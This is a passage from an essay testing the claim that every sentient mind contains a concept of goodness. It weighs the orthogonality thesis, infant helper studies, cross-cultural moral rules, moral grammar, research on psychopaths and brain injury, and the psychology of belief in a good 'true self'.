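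*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis as unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve the needs of living things, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible, but it is also true of crocodiles, and it doesn't follow that their values include much goodness. Nor does it follow that a machine that didn't evolve would have values like those of organisms. Bostrom would expect an evolved, intelligent alien to care about food, injury and perhaps its young, and a social one to resent free-riders, but he says an artificial mind needn't care about any of these for its own sake.

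A comment in the online discussion *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* suggests a way to accept part of both views. Some values help creatures leave more descendants than other values do, and a tendency to reason morally may be one of the things that helps. If so, the minds that exist could be much more alike than the full range of possible minds.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers the more hopeful possibility that, if moral truths are like mathematical ones, artificial minds may discover and adopt them. Sekatskaya expects this to fail if people force the machines to obey, since a machine would not willingly keep norms that people had used to suppress its autonomy. But even without coercion, a machine could discover a moral truth without adopting it as a goal, just as a proof can convince a mathematician that a theorem is true without making her want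 anything new.

### What is left of the claim?

One true morality could exist despite these arguments, but the claim that every sentient mind contains it is much more doubtful. If "every" includes all possible minds, the creature that feels only warmth and cold is probably a counterexample, unless morality is very simple or nothing so simple can feel. The claim that every mind contains all of goodness is even easier to refute, because a mind with only part of it would be a counterexample. Personal goals may well hide goodness in people like Fred, who believes that hatred is no reason to kill, but they can't hide it in a mind that never had any.

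Geddes limits his claim to sentient minds, which excludes any paperclip maker that feels nothing. But someone might build one that feels joy at every new clip and misery when the wire runs out. Like the mouse that flees its own pain, this machine might respond only to its own misery. Unless feeling requires much more than it seems to, the restricted claim holds for only a small part of goodness.

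A defender could instead limit the claim to minds that exist. Yudkowsky's trillion-bit descriptions would then be irrelevant, since nobody has built more than a tiny fraction of the minds they describe. If all known sentient minds evolved under similar pressures, they might have much in common that researchers could look for. But a defender who limits the claim this way gives up Geddes's view that the presence of goodness follows from what a mind is. The narrower claim also doesn't cover the machine he was worried about, which nobody had built.

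## Do all human beings have the same moral knowledge?

If the presence claim is limited to minds that exist, it is easiest to defend for human beings. Humans belong to a single species, and biologists expect complex organs such as the eye to have the same basic design in all members of a species. If humans don't share a complete morality with each other, it is hard to see why they would share one with mice and machines.

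### Helpers and hinderers

Some of the best-known evidence for inborn morality comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), in which babies watched a wooden climber with large eyes try and fail to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it up, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. Once the babies lost interest, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Of the 16 ten-month-olds, 14 reached for the helper, as did all 12 of the six-month-olds. When the characters pushed a lifeless object instead, the babies had no clear preference, so they didn't seem to be choosing the helper just because it pushed upwards.

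Kiley Hamlin, the psychologist who led the study, came to think that people have an innate "moral core". In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013), she describes it as staying essentially intact throughout life and constraining what people learn from experience. On her view, as on Geddes's, growing up doesn't replace what was there at the start. But a core is only part of morality. A baby who likes helpers may have no idea that people should keep promises, and may not mind if someone helps a thief.

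Other psychologists doubted that the babies were judging anyone. In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top. Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) that babies enjoyed the bouncing and liked whichever character they had seen alongside it. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill, after the hinderer pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that babies have to understand what the climber wants to judge the characters, and that they preferred the helper when the climber kept its eyes on the top of the hill. In Scarf's version, the climber's eyes didn't show as clearly where it was trying to go.

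Some replications failed even with Hamlin's help. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed her detailed advice and showed animated films to 32 infants, 16 of whom reached for the helper.

The largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, involved 37 laboratories on five continents. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that the laboratories tested 1,018 babies and included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in the analysis. About 49 per cent of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper. Among babies who saw the characters push a lifeless object, about 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

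Hamlin helped carry out this replication. Michael Frank, a founder of the ManyBabies project, praised her in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) for seeing it through even though the result called some of her own work into question. Frank thinks the original finding may have been a false positive, but he also thinks the films may have been unsuitable, perhaps because they were too fast. Testing a thousand babies can average out the differences between them, but every laboratory used the same films, so the project tested only one version of the show. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Frank and Hamlin, adds that the pandemic may have affected the babies. These explanations are possible, but if experts can't tell in advance which films will work, they can blame the films for any result they don't like.

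The pooled results of many studies are more favourable. In 2018, Margoni and Surian estimated that about two infants in three choose the character who behaves well, but they also found signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants, puts the figure at 64 per cent and finds no sign of publication bias. However, larger studies reported smaller effects, which suggests that the true figure is somewhat lower.

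Even if 64 per cent is right, this average doesn't show that every baby prefers helpers, as the presence claim requires. Suppose 28 babies in every 100 always choose the helper and the other 72 choose at random. Half of the 72, or 36, will pick the helper by luck, which makes 64. A slight preference in all 100 babies could produce the same total. Testing the same babies repeatedly could separate these possibilities, but McMillan and colleagues warn that many measures used with infants give inconsistent results when repeated.

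Hamlin's group has since had more success with a different story. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 24 infants at home watched recordings over a video call of a bear who kept dropping a ball. One rabbit always gave it back and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. So babies can show the preference after watching films, at least films of real puppets.

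But the infants had trouble when a rabbit behaved inconsistently. In another experiment, one rabbit acted the same way four times and then did the opposite once. The infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit in only one of the researchers' analyses, and they gave no sign of noticing the change. When the odd act came first, they showed no preference. Adults are rarely as consistent as the rabbits in the first experiment, so an ability to judge only consistent helpers and thieves would be of limited use to infants.

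Babies can also learn something about helping in eleven months. To leave less time for learning, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Sicily. The babies saw two films side by side, each with two plain grey balls. In both films, one ball tried to climb a slope. The second ball pushed it up in one film and down in the other. Of 18 newborns, 14 looked longer at the helping, for an average of 46 seconds against 30. Another 18 saw films in which the pushed ball never moved by itself, and they had no overall preference. The researchers then repeated the main test with 18 new babies, and again 14 looked longer at the helping.

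Newborns have had almost no chance to learn what helping looks like, so this is the best evidence in these studies for something inborn. The groups were small, though, and Geraci and colleagues say that the babies may have been responding to something social rather than moral. In the helping film, both balls end up going the same way, and babies may like to watch things that move together. Babies may also look longer at something without approving of it, as adults do when they slow down to look at a car crash.

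Hamlin is also an author of the newborn study, so she has helped produce some of the strongest recent evidence on each side. According to the programme notes for *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an interview on the podcast It's Innate, she has lately struggled to repeat classic findings in her laboratory, though not online. Nobody yet has a good explanation for this. If the preference for helpers is real, it supports the idea that babies have an inborn disposition towards one small part of morality. It doesn't support the idea that they have a stored moral code, because a baby could prefer helpers without any rule about who deserves help.

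### Seven rules in sixty societies

Locke thought that almost every moral rule was rejected by some society, while David Hume thought that people in all nations admire certain qualities, such as courage and fidelity. Anthropologists now have enough records to check. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) conclude that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong".

Their theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Two hunters who both want the same deer can fight over it, but both may do better if they divide it or if the second accepts that the first got there before him. From the mathematics of such situations, Curry and colleagues derived seven kinds of behaviour that they expected every society to consider good:

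- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

To test this, they sampled 60 societies from all over the world from an archive of anthropologists' reports. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained observer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. Searches for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read all of them, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and settled disagreements by discussion.

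The 761 paragraphs contained 962 such judgments, and 961 of them were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where one anthropologist reported that people admired a man who stole openly from others because it showed that he wasn't afraid of them. According to seven other paragraphs, people in Chuuk valued respect for property.

This agreement is impressive and makes Locke's claim look exaggerated, but the evidence has gaps. The researchers found an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, or about 264 of the 420 possible combinations of society and behaviour. They found nothing in the archive about the rest. That isn't evidence of disagreement, since an anthropologist may not have bothered to write down that people love their children, but it isn't evidence of agreement either. The coders also counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family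 loyalty" as approval, which made positive judgments easier to find than negative ones. For fair division, the first two readers and the third agreed little better than chance before they talked, mainly because the third had included ordinary sharing.

In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to search for words connected with the seven values in texts about another 196 societies. They again found most of the values in most societies. Researchers can cover more text by counting words than by reading, but they are less able to tell what people meant by the words.

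People can agree on all seven headings and still disagree about nearly every case, which is a more serious difficulty for the presence claim. In the codebook that Curry and colleagues used, respecting property includes not stealing "from your group at least", so a raider who robs only foreigners counts as agreeing with someone who thinks it is wrong to steal from anybody. Helping the group includes going to war to defend it, and helping the family includes giving relatives preferential treatment. A judge who acquits his guilty nephew has followed one of the seven rules, but many people would call him corrupt.

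Societies may all value reciprocity and still disagree about revenge. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, along with gratitude and paying debts. They cite earlier research on 168 societies, which found that people in 90 thought it legitimate for a family to avenge one of its members. Only 38 of those 90 considered it a moral duty. Someone whose brother has been killed would therefore get quite different advice in different places.

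Societies also have to decide what to do when duties conflict. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages about such conflicts apart from the one from Chuuk, and half of them concerned a choice between helping one's family and helping one's group. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 different orders, all of which are consistent with the finding that everyone thinks all seven are good. An older survey of values in 20 countries, which Curry and colleagues summarise in their supplement, found that societies did rank values differently. Tradition and conformity mattered more in communal societies, while people in societies based more on contracts gave greater weight to choosing their own way of life.

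For cases where forms of cooperation conflict, Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation. They would expect people to condemn bank robbers' loyalty to each other, for example, because it harms the wider society. But people still have to decide which form of cooperation is larger or more important, and they often disagree about that. A soldier who deserts to look after his dying mother and the officer who arrests him may both believe in cooperation but disagree about whether the soldier's duty to his family or to the army comes first.

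Curry has made stronger claims to journalists than the data support. In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, he says that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". This suggests that people everywhere would give similar answers to moral questions, which the study didn't test. An article on the study in TVOL (2018), an online magazine about evolution, says that there is "a common core of universal moral principles", and "common core" is a fair description of the results.

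Agreement between societies also doesn't show that the seven rules are inborn. Most peoples who live by the sea have boats, because anyone who wants to cross water will sooner or later think of floating on something. People who live together may likewise discover that it helps to repay favours. Curry and colleagues accept this, since they say that morality consists partly of inventions and institutions. So their results fit the view that people could work out these rules for themselves at least as well as the view that people are born with them. *Morality as Natural History* (Curry, 2004) describes moral values as the goals of traits that evolved to make cooperation possible. If that is right, a sentient creature whose ancestors never needed to cooperate would have no reason to have these values.

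### Is there a moral grammar?

Some psychologists think people share a way of analysing actions rather than a list of rules. John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, compares this to grammar. Children learn to speak without anyone explaining grammar to them, and adults can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to say why. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that children are born with a good deal of grammatical structure. Mikhail argues that they are born with moral structure too.

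His main examples are about runaway trains. In one, a train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path. In a study of several thousand internet users that Mikhail and colleagues published in 2007, about 85 per cent said turning the train was permissible, but only about 12 per cent said so about a closely matched case of pushing the man. Many couldn't give a good reason for treating the cases differently.

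Mikhail explains this by steps that people carry out without noticing. They first work out what the agent causes, and then which effects are his goal, which are means to it and which are side effects. The man on the side track dies as a side effect of turning the train, because the plan would work if he weren't there. Pushing the man off the bridge is an assault, and the plan depends on it. People then apply a rule that forbids using assault as a means, and another that can allow harm as a side effect when it prevents greater harm and there is no better way. Mikhail thinks nobody teaches children these distinctions, yet children of three or four already treat an intended harm differently from an accident.

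If Mikhail is right, part of morality is in people's minds as something close to stored content, although they can't put it into words. Lawyers and philosophers would be writing down rules that everybody already uses, as grammarians do. This is probably the best human evidence for Geddes's idea that people can have a moral concept without being able to define it.

Later evidence supports the idea that people share the distinction, though they can disagree about whether a given action is allowed. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the responses of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem. In every country, people approved more of turning the train than of pushing the man, but the share who approved of each action varied a good deal from country to country.

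The comparison with grammar also leaves much for people to learn. Children born in Lisbon and Osaka may start with the same grammatical equipment, but they grow up speaking Portuguese and Japanese. If morality works the same way, children could start with the same moral equipment and grow up with moralities as different as those two languages.

The American philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that morality is learned and that moral psychologists have overestimated how much of it people share. In 2007 he wrote that moral rules show "amazing variation across cultures", and pointed to societies that approved of cannibalism, headhunting or killing people for entertainment. One could reply that even headhunters forbid killing their neighbours without a reason, but Prinz thinks this is too vague to count as a shared rule, because it doesn't specify who counts as a neighbour or what counts as a reason.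 He also thinks that any group that let its members kill each other at will would soon fall apart, so an inborn rule isn't needed to explain why such groups are hard to find.

According to Prinz, children don't need inborn morality because they get plenty of instruction. Parents punish them for hitting, withdraw affection and ask them how the other child feels. Children already have emotions such as fear, sadness and anger, which they need for other purposes, and discipline teaches them to feel bad about certain acts. On his view, guilt is largely sadness that children have learned to feel about harming someone. The same process could teach a child to feel guilty about eating pork.

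Mikhail's supporters could answer that parents who tell a child not to hit never explain the difference between means and side effects. But Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in 2016 that people can learn such distinctions without an explanation, by noticing which examples are missing. Suppose a boy is equally likely to do something harmful or to let something harmful happen. If the rule forbids both, the chance that his first four scoldings are all for doing harm is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16, whereas if it forbids only doing harm, all four are certain to be for that. Four scoldings for doing harm therefore favour the narrower rule by 16 to 1.

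This weakens the argument that moral distinctions must be inborn because nobody teaches them. It doesn't show that Prinz is right about everything, since the boy still has to care about the scoldings and to tell doing from letting happen. A reasonable view is that people are born with some of what moral knowledge requires, and that families and societies do much to shape it. Ruth, the landlord, would then be like Leibniz's block of marble, but with only a few faint veins, so that a sculptor could carve several different figures from it.

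### What psychopaths know

Most people may learn or inherit the same basic morality, but the presence claim is that everyone has it, including people who hurt others without remorse. Psychologists usually identify psychopaths with Robert Hare's checklist. An interviewer scores the person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 traits, such as lying, lack of guilt and lack of empathy. Researchers commonly treat a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy.

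James Blair wanted to know whether psychopaths understand what makes an act morally wrong. He used a test that psychologists had developed for children. Most children think that a pupil shouldn't talk in class unless the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it. The first rule is conventional and the second is moral. Even children of about four can usually tell the difference.

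In 1995, Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders separated the two kinds of rule in the usual way, but the psychopaths did not. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

Blair expected the confined psychopaths he studied to treat hitting as merely against the rules, like talking in class. Instead they said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. He suspected that they were trying to seem reformed because they wanted to be released. If so, they may have called everything wrong to be safe because they didn't know which acts really were, or they may have known and exaggerated.

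In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version that made this strategy useless. They gave 109 prisoners a list of 16 acts, told them that other people had judged exactly eight to be morally wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify those eight. The prisoners could no longer call every act wrong, and anyone who wanted to look good had a reason to sort the acts correctly.

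Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as those with low scores, though some traits on the checklist and low intelligence were associated with poorer results. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do know.

A prisoner can pass the new test by knowing what other people think, just as a human reader can pick out the pebblesorters' correct heaps. The test stops prisoners from exaggerating their disapproval, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they disapprove of anything.

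*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, compared psychopaths with other offenders and with healthy people. It also found much the same pattern of judgments about moral dilemmas in all three groups. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgment, with correlations of about 0.16 for decisions about dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between people in decisions about dilemmas and about 1 per cent in moral reasoning.

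The distinction between moral and conventional rules may be a poor test of moral knowledge. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many thought this was wrong today but had been acceptable centuries ago, when the rules allowed it. The whipping does the same harm in both cases, so these people were treating its wrongness as partly dependent on the rules. They would fail Blair's test on that question, but nobody would conclude that they lack a conscience.

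So the evidence is now against the view that psychopaths don't know ordinary moral rules. It fits better with the last of the five ways in which goodness might be in Ruth's mind, where she knows which of her acts wronged her tenants and doesn't care. This supports the presence claim a little, because the people who seem least likely to have moral knowledge turn out to have some. But these tests use easy cases, such as hitting a child. Someone could pass them without a complete concept of goodness, just as someone can add 7 and 5 without knowing all of arithmetic. Internalists would also doubt that a man who feels nothing when he calls an act wrong is making a moral judgment.

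Geddes's explanation of wickedness doesn't fit psychopaths well either. He says that a mind's own goals hide its goodness, but psychopaths mostly want what other people want, including money, sex, status and excitement. They seem to lack something other people have, since Blair found that they react less to signs of distress, such as a picture of a crying face. He thinks that most children learn not to hurt others because the victim's distress upsets them, and that a child who doesn't feel this can learn the rule but has little reason of his own to follow it. If Blair is right, taking away a psychopath's greed wouldn't uncover any concern for other people.

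### Damage to the brain, early and late

Studying brain injuries is another way to find out whether moral knowledge is there from the start. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, sometimes changes an adult's character. Patients may lose their jobs and marriages through reckless decisions and stop caring how others feel. Yet many can still say what a decent person would do, and in laboratory tests they reason about moral problems much as they presumably did before the injury.

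In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio and colleagues described two people who had suffered damage to the same brain region as babies. A car had run over one, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. The other, a man of 23, had surgery for a brain tumour at three months. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings had no similar problems.

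As they grew older, punishment had little effect on either of them. The woman stole from her family and shops, lied constantly and later neglected her baby. The man also stole and lied, was sometimes violent and didn't look after his child. Neither showed much guilt. Their intelligence was normal, so they weren't just slow to understand what people told them.

Anderson and colleagues then gave the two young adults moral problems, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Patients injured in adulthood can usually discuss whether this would be right or wrong, even though they have difficulty acting on what they know. The two young adults thought mainly about whether the man would get caught and punished, as quite young children often do. They seemed never to have acquired the moral knowledge that the other patients had.

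This difference counts against the idea that a moral code is stored in every brain from birth. Losing the prefrontal cortex should erase such a code at any age if it is stored there, and leave it intact at any age if it is stored elsewhere. The results make more sense if people need the region to learn morality but can keep much of what they have learned if they later lose it. Similarly, someone who goes deaf at 40 can still speak, but a baby born deaf will have great trouble learning to.

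Two patients are a very small sample, and no two injuries are exactly alike. But in 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group. They asked patients about selfish acts, such as lying on a tax return or harming someone to get ahead. Patients whose damage to the region occurred in childhood or adolescence were more willing to approve of such acts than people without brain damage, while those whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected them as firmly as people without brain damage did.

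A moral nativist can accept these findings. An inborn disposition may need a working prefrontal cortex to develop, and an early injury may have stopped that development. This is a good defence of the view that people are born with a tendency to become moral. Mencius, for example, could say that the injury had killed the moral "sprouts" he thought everyone is born with.

Geddes's view that a complete concept of goodness was already there is harder to defend. No one has found a trace of it in what the two patients said or did, though their parents spent years trying to bring it out. Geddes could reply that they had the concept all along and that the injury cut them off from it, but then a road accident and a tumour would have hidden it, rather than the patients' goals.

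## Why do people believe that everyone is good deep down?

When Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, becomes generous, readers tend to think he has found out who he really was all along. Few would say that about a generous man who became a miser. *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, 2017) uses Scrooge to introduce what psychologists call the "true self", the part of a person that supposedly makes him who he is, deep down. People seem to think this part is good. If psychologists can explain why people think so without assuming that it is good, the claim that every mind contains a complete concept of goodness may appeal to people largely because of a habit of thought.

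### Changes for better and worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people about strangers who had changed. Some participants read about a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read the reverse. Everyone read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four that had nothing to do with morality, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs.

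Participants then chose whether the man's "true self", his "surface self" or neither had caused each change. The researchers described the true self as the deepest, most essential aspect of his being, and the surface self as the things he had learned from society or others. Participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad changes.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans and found the same pattern, but the effect was about half as large. On average, participants credited the true self with 68 per cent of the good changes, 54 per cent of the bad ones and 37 per cent of the neutral ones.

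The stories differed a good deal. When an alcoholic changed for the better, 65 per cent of participants credited the true self, and when the change went the other way, only 35 per cent did. But the story about a boss came out in reverse. Only 44 per cent saw the true self in the boss who improved, while 59 per cent saw it in the boss who got worse. (When participants rated on a nine-point scale how true the boss was now being to himself or herself, the improved boss did score slightly higher.)

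So people think some badness is deep down. Lee and Feldman also asked people to rate how good and how bad true selves are, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated the average person's true self 72 for goodness and 27 for badness, and their own 83 and 15. These ratings suggest people believe the true self is mostly good, which is a weaker belief than the presence claim.

The wording of the choice may have affected the answers. As Lee and Feldman acknowledge, it told participants that the surface self consists of what people learn from others. Someone who thinks drinkers pick up the habit from friends might choose the surface self for that reason alone. The stories also gave no reason for the changes in people, and some participants complained that they didn't have enough information to judge. Most answered anyway, so they must have relied heavily on what they already believed about people.

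### Liberals and conservatives

Newman and colleagues suspected that people were relying on their own values. In a second experiment, 201 liberals and conservatives read about people who had changed. In the changes that conservatives would be more likely to welcome, someone went from homosexual to heterosexual, unpatriotic to patriotic, atheist to religious, or promiscuous to monogamous. In the changes that liberals would be more likely to welcome, someone stopped denying global warming and supported the environment, stopped being sexist, went from greedy to generous, or stopped vandalising abortion clinics.

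Participants rated how strongly they agreed that "there was always something deep within them calling them to" the new behaviour, and that this true self had then emerged. This is very close to what Geddes says about Universal Morality.

Each side was more inclined to see the true self in changes towards its own values. The effect was small in 2014, but Lee and Feldman found a much larger one. These are their average ratings on a nine-point scale:

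| Participants | Changes in the liberal direction | Changes in the conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The differences were largest at the political extremes. Participants who called themselves extremely conservative gave the conservative changes 7.03, while self-described extreme liberals gave them 4.34. Conservatives were less hostile to the liberal changes than liberals were to the conservative ones, perhaps because few people of any party object to someone becoming generous or giving up vandalism.

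Mark Pierpont believed, as his church taught, that homosexuality was wrong, but he was attracted to men. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, the philosopher Joshua Knobe reports that most of the public would find Pierpont's true self in his desires, while most philosophers would find it in the values he endorses. In research by Newman, Bloom and Knobe on a similar case, liberals tended to say that the man's desire for men came from his true self, while conservatives tended to say that his belief did.

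In a reversed version of the story, a man approved of same-sex couples but felt repelled by them. Many participants counted both the approval and the revulsion as part of his true self. People can therefore think of a true self as divided, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a complete goodness that only needs uncovering.

### Misanthropes, assassins and students

Perhaps only cheerful people believe in hidden goodness, so De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, tested whether misanthropes believe in it too. They gave 280 Americans six of the stories. Some participants predicted whether the person in each story would go back to his old ways, and others said how far he was now being true to himself. At the end, everyone rated statements about whether other people can be trusted, to measure their misanthropy.

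More misanthropic participants were more likely to expect a reformed man to relapse, but they were about as likely as everyone else to see his true self in the improvement. Even the roughly 40 people with the highest misanthropy scores gave improvements an average true-self rating of 5.92 out of 9, compared with 4.10 for deteriorations. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that misanthropes think people have goodness in them but will fail to live up to it. Geddes could similarly say that minds have goodness in them but their goals keep them from living up to it.

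A second experiment avoided the phrase "true self", in case it was prompting people to say something uplifting. Participants read about John, a professional assassin who feels that killing is wrong but likes the money. In one version, he decides to quit, but the money tempts him to kill again. In the other, he decides to carry on killing, but his conscience leads him to look for a peaceful job. People, including misanthropes, were much more willing to accuse John of weakness of will when he gave in to the money than when he gave in to his conscience. De Freitas and colleagues think this is because people identify John with the part of him that wants to do right. They may be correct, but "weak" is also a criticism, and participants may simply not have wanted to criticise anyone for deciding not to kill.

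De Freitas and colleagues also tested people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. In all four countries, participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones, and by about the same margin. But the share of good changes they attributed to it varied, from 63 per cent in the United States and 54 per cent in Russia to 44 per cent in Singapore and 42 per cent in Colombia. So participants in Singapore and Colombia usually didn't attribute a good change to the true self, but they were even less likely to attribute a bad one to it.

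The participants outside the United States came from universities, which leaves out most of the world's ways of life. The researchers chose their countries using a contrast between "independent" and "interdependent" cultures. According to *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion at the International Cognition & Culture Institute, many anthropologists find this contrast too vague to be worth discussing. In her reply, Nina Strohminger accepts that nobody has shown the belief to be universal. To find out whether it is, the researchers would need to test hunter-gatherers and herders, as De Freitas and colleagues themselves recommend.

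### Why people might think this way

Perhaps people believe in good true selves because the belief is pleasant. It makes other people seem safer to deal with, and it flatters the believer. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman doubt that flattery is the main reason, because people usually judge themselves more kindly than others, yet they believe that everyone's true self is good. Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble ‘True Self’ May Help Heal Our Divisions* reports research by De Freitas and Mina Cikara in which participants believed this even of members of groups they disliked. Still, Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 11 points better than the average person's, so flattery may play some part.

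Strohminger and her co-authors prefer an explanation based on psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden essence that makes them what they are. People readily suppose that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger, and that the tiger would still have it if someone shaved off its stripes. They may think about people the same way.

People also seem to think that the essences of both people and things are good. In one experiment, participants read about a nation where some regions had morally good laws and others had bad ones, and they tended to say that the good laws reflected what the nation really was. People also think that rock bands, universities, scientific papers and conferences stay more like themselves when they improve than when they get worse. Strohminger and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine anyone having an emotional need to believe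 that all conferences are good deep down.

Essentialism still leaves much unexplained. Andrew Christy, a psychologist who studied its role in the belief in true selves, reviewed Lee and Feldman's paper and objected to their using his work to explain why people think true selves are good. His experiments hadn't looked at that question, according to *Reply to decision letter #372*. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people think of an essence as a purpose and assume that a human being's purpose is to be good, but they present this as a possibility for others to test.

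It is also unclear why people believe in moral goodness deep down, rather than brilliance or beauty. One suggestion is that people pay special attention to morality because they depend on each other so much. Relatives of people with dementia seem to pay it this attention. They see a patient as more changed "deep down" by frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral behaviour, than by Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory.

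### Is there a true self?

Some psychologists have thought that true selves exist. Carl Rogers, for example, believed that people hide theirs behind a false front. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman conclude that the true self people ordinarily believe in is "a hopeful phantasm", and give two reasons why science can't use it.

What people see deep down in someone depends on their own values. If a liberal and a conservative examine the same man and each finds their own values in him, they don't seem to be observing him at all. Also, no evidence counts against the belief that someone is good deep down. People will say this about a man even if everything he has ever done suggests otherwise.

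These are good reasons not to trust what people say about true selves, but they don't quite rule out that true selves exist. People once disagreed about what lay on the far side of the Moon, and many of them probably imagined what they hoped to find, but the far side was still there. A psychologist could define a true self more carefully, for example as the desires that a person keeps for years and still approves of after thinking them over, and then look for those desires. Some people's lasting desires might turn out to be kind and other people's cruel, so this research could show that the presence claim is false.

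The belief may be useful even if it is false. People who feel true to themselves tend to be happier, and some psychologists take this as evidence that a true self exists. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) offer a simpler explanation. Most people have learned that a good life means following one's true self, so when they feel authentic, they take it as a sign that they are living well. This would make them happier whether or not they had a true self.

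### Does explaining the belief refute it?

A defender of the presence claim can fairly reply that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Suppose a woman hears drops on her roof and concludes that it is raining. Her husband tells her that the neighbour's sprinkler hits the roof every evening at this time. It may still be raining, but the sound no longer gives her much reason to think so, because she would have heard it whether or not it was raining. If she has also seen people with umbrellas at the far end of the street, she still has good reason to think it is raining.

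Some numbers show how much an explanation like this can do. Suppose Tom would give the presence claim a 20 per cent chance if he ignored the common feeling that people are good deep down. He thinks people would be 95 per cent likely to have this feeling if the claim were true, and only 30 per cent likely if it were false. The feeling then raises his estimate to 44 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44

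After reading the psychology, Tom decides that people would be 90 per cent likely, rather than 30 per cent, to have the feeling even if the claim were false. This lowers his estimate that the claim is true to 21 per cent. The explanation has removed nearly all of the increase that came from the feeling, but his estimate is still not below the 20 per cent he started with.

Tom has good reason to think that people would feel that everyone is good deep down even if it weren't true, because they feel the same way about nations and conferences. A conference has no mind, so it can't contain a concept of goodness. If people see goodness deep down in a conference, they could easily see it in a man who has none.

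The political results give him another reason. If people could detect one goodness in everyone, liberals and conservatives should agree about which changes bring it out. Geddes thinks each observer's goals distort the goodness he sees in himself and others, which would explain the disagreement. But if the distortion is bad enough to make people disagree about whether religion or atheism comes from deep within, their impressions are poor evidence of what is there.

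Also, even if the feeling were reliable, it would not be enough to establish Geddes's claim. The experiments covered only beliefs about human beings, so they don't show what people would think is deep down in a mouse or a machine. A participant who thinks that something inside a cruel man calls him to be kind has credited the man with one good motive, which he could have without a complete concept of goodness.

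This argument resembles Street's evolutionary argument against moral realism, but it challenges much less, because someone can be quite sure that cruelty is wrong and still doubt that every cruel person knows it.

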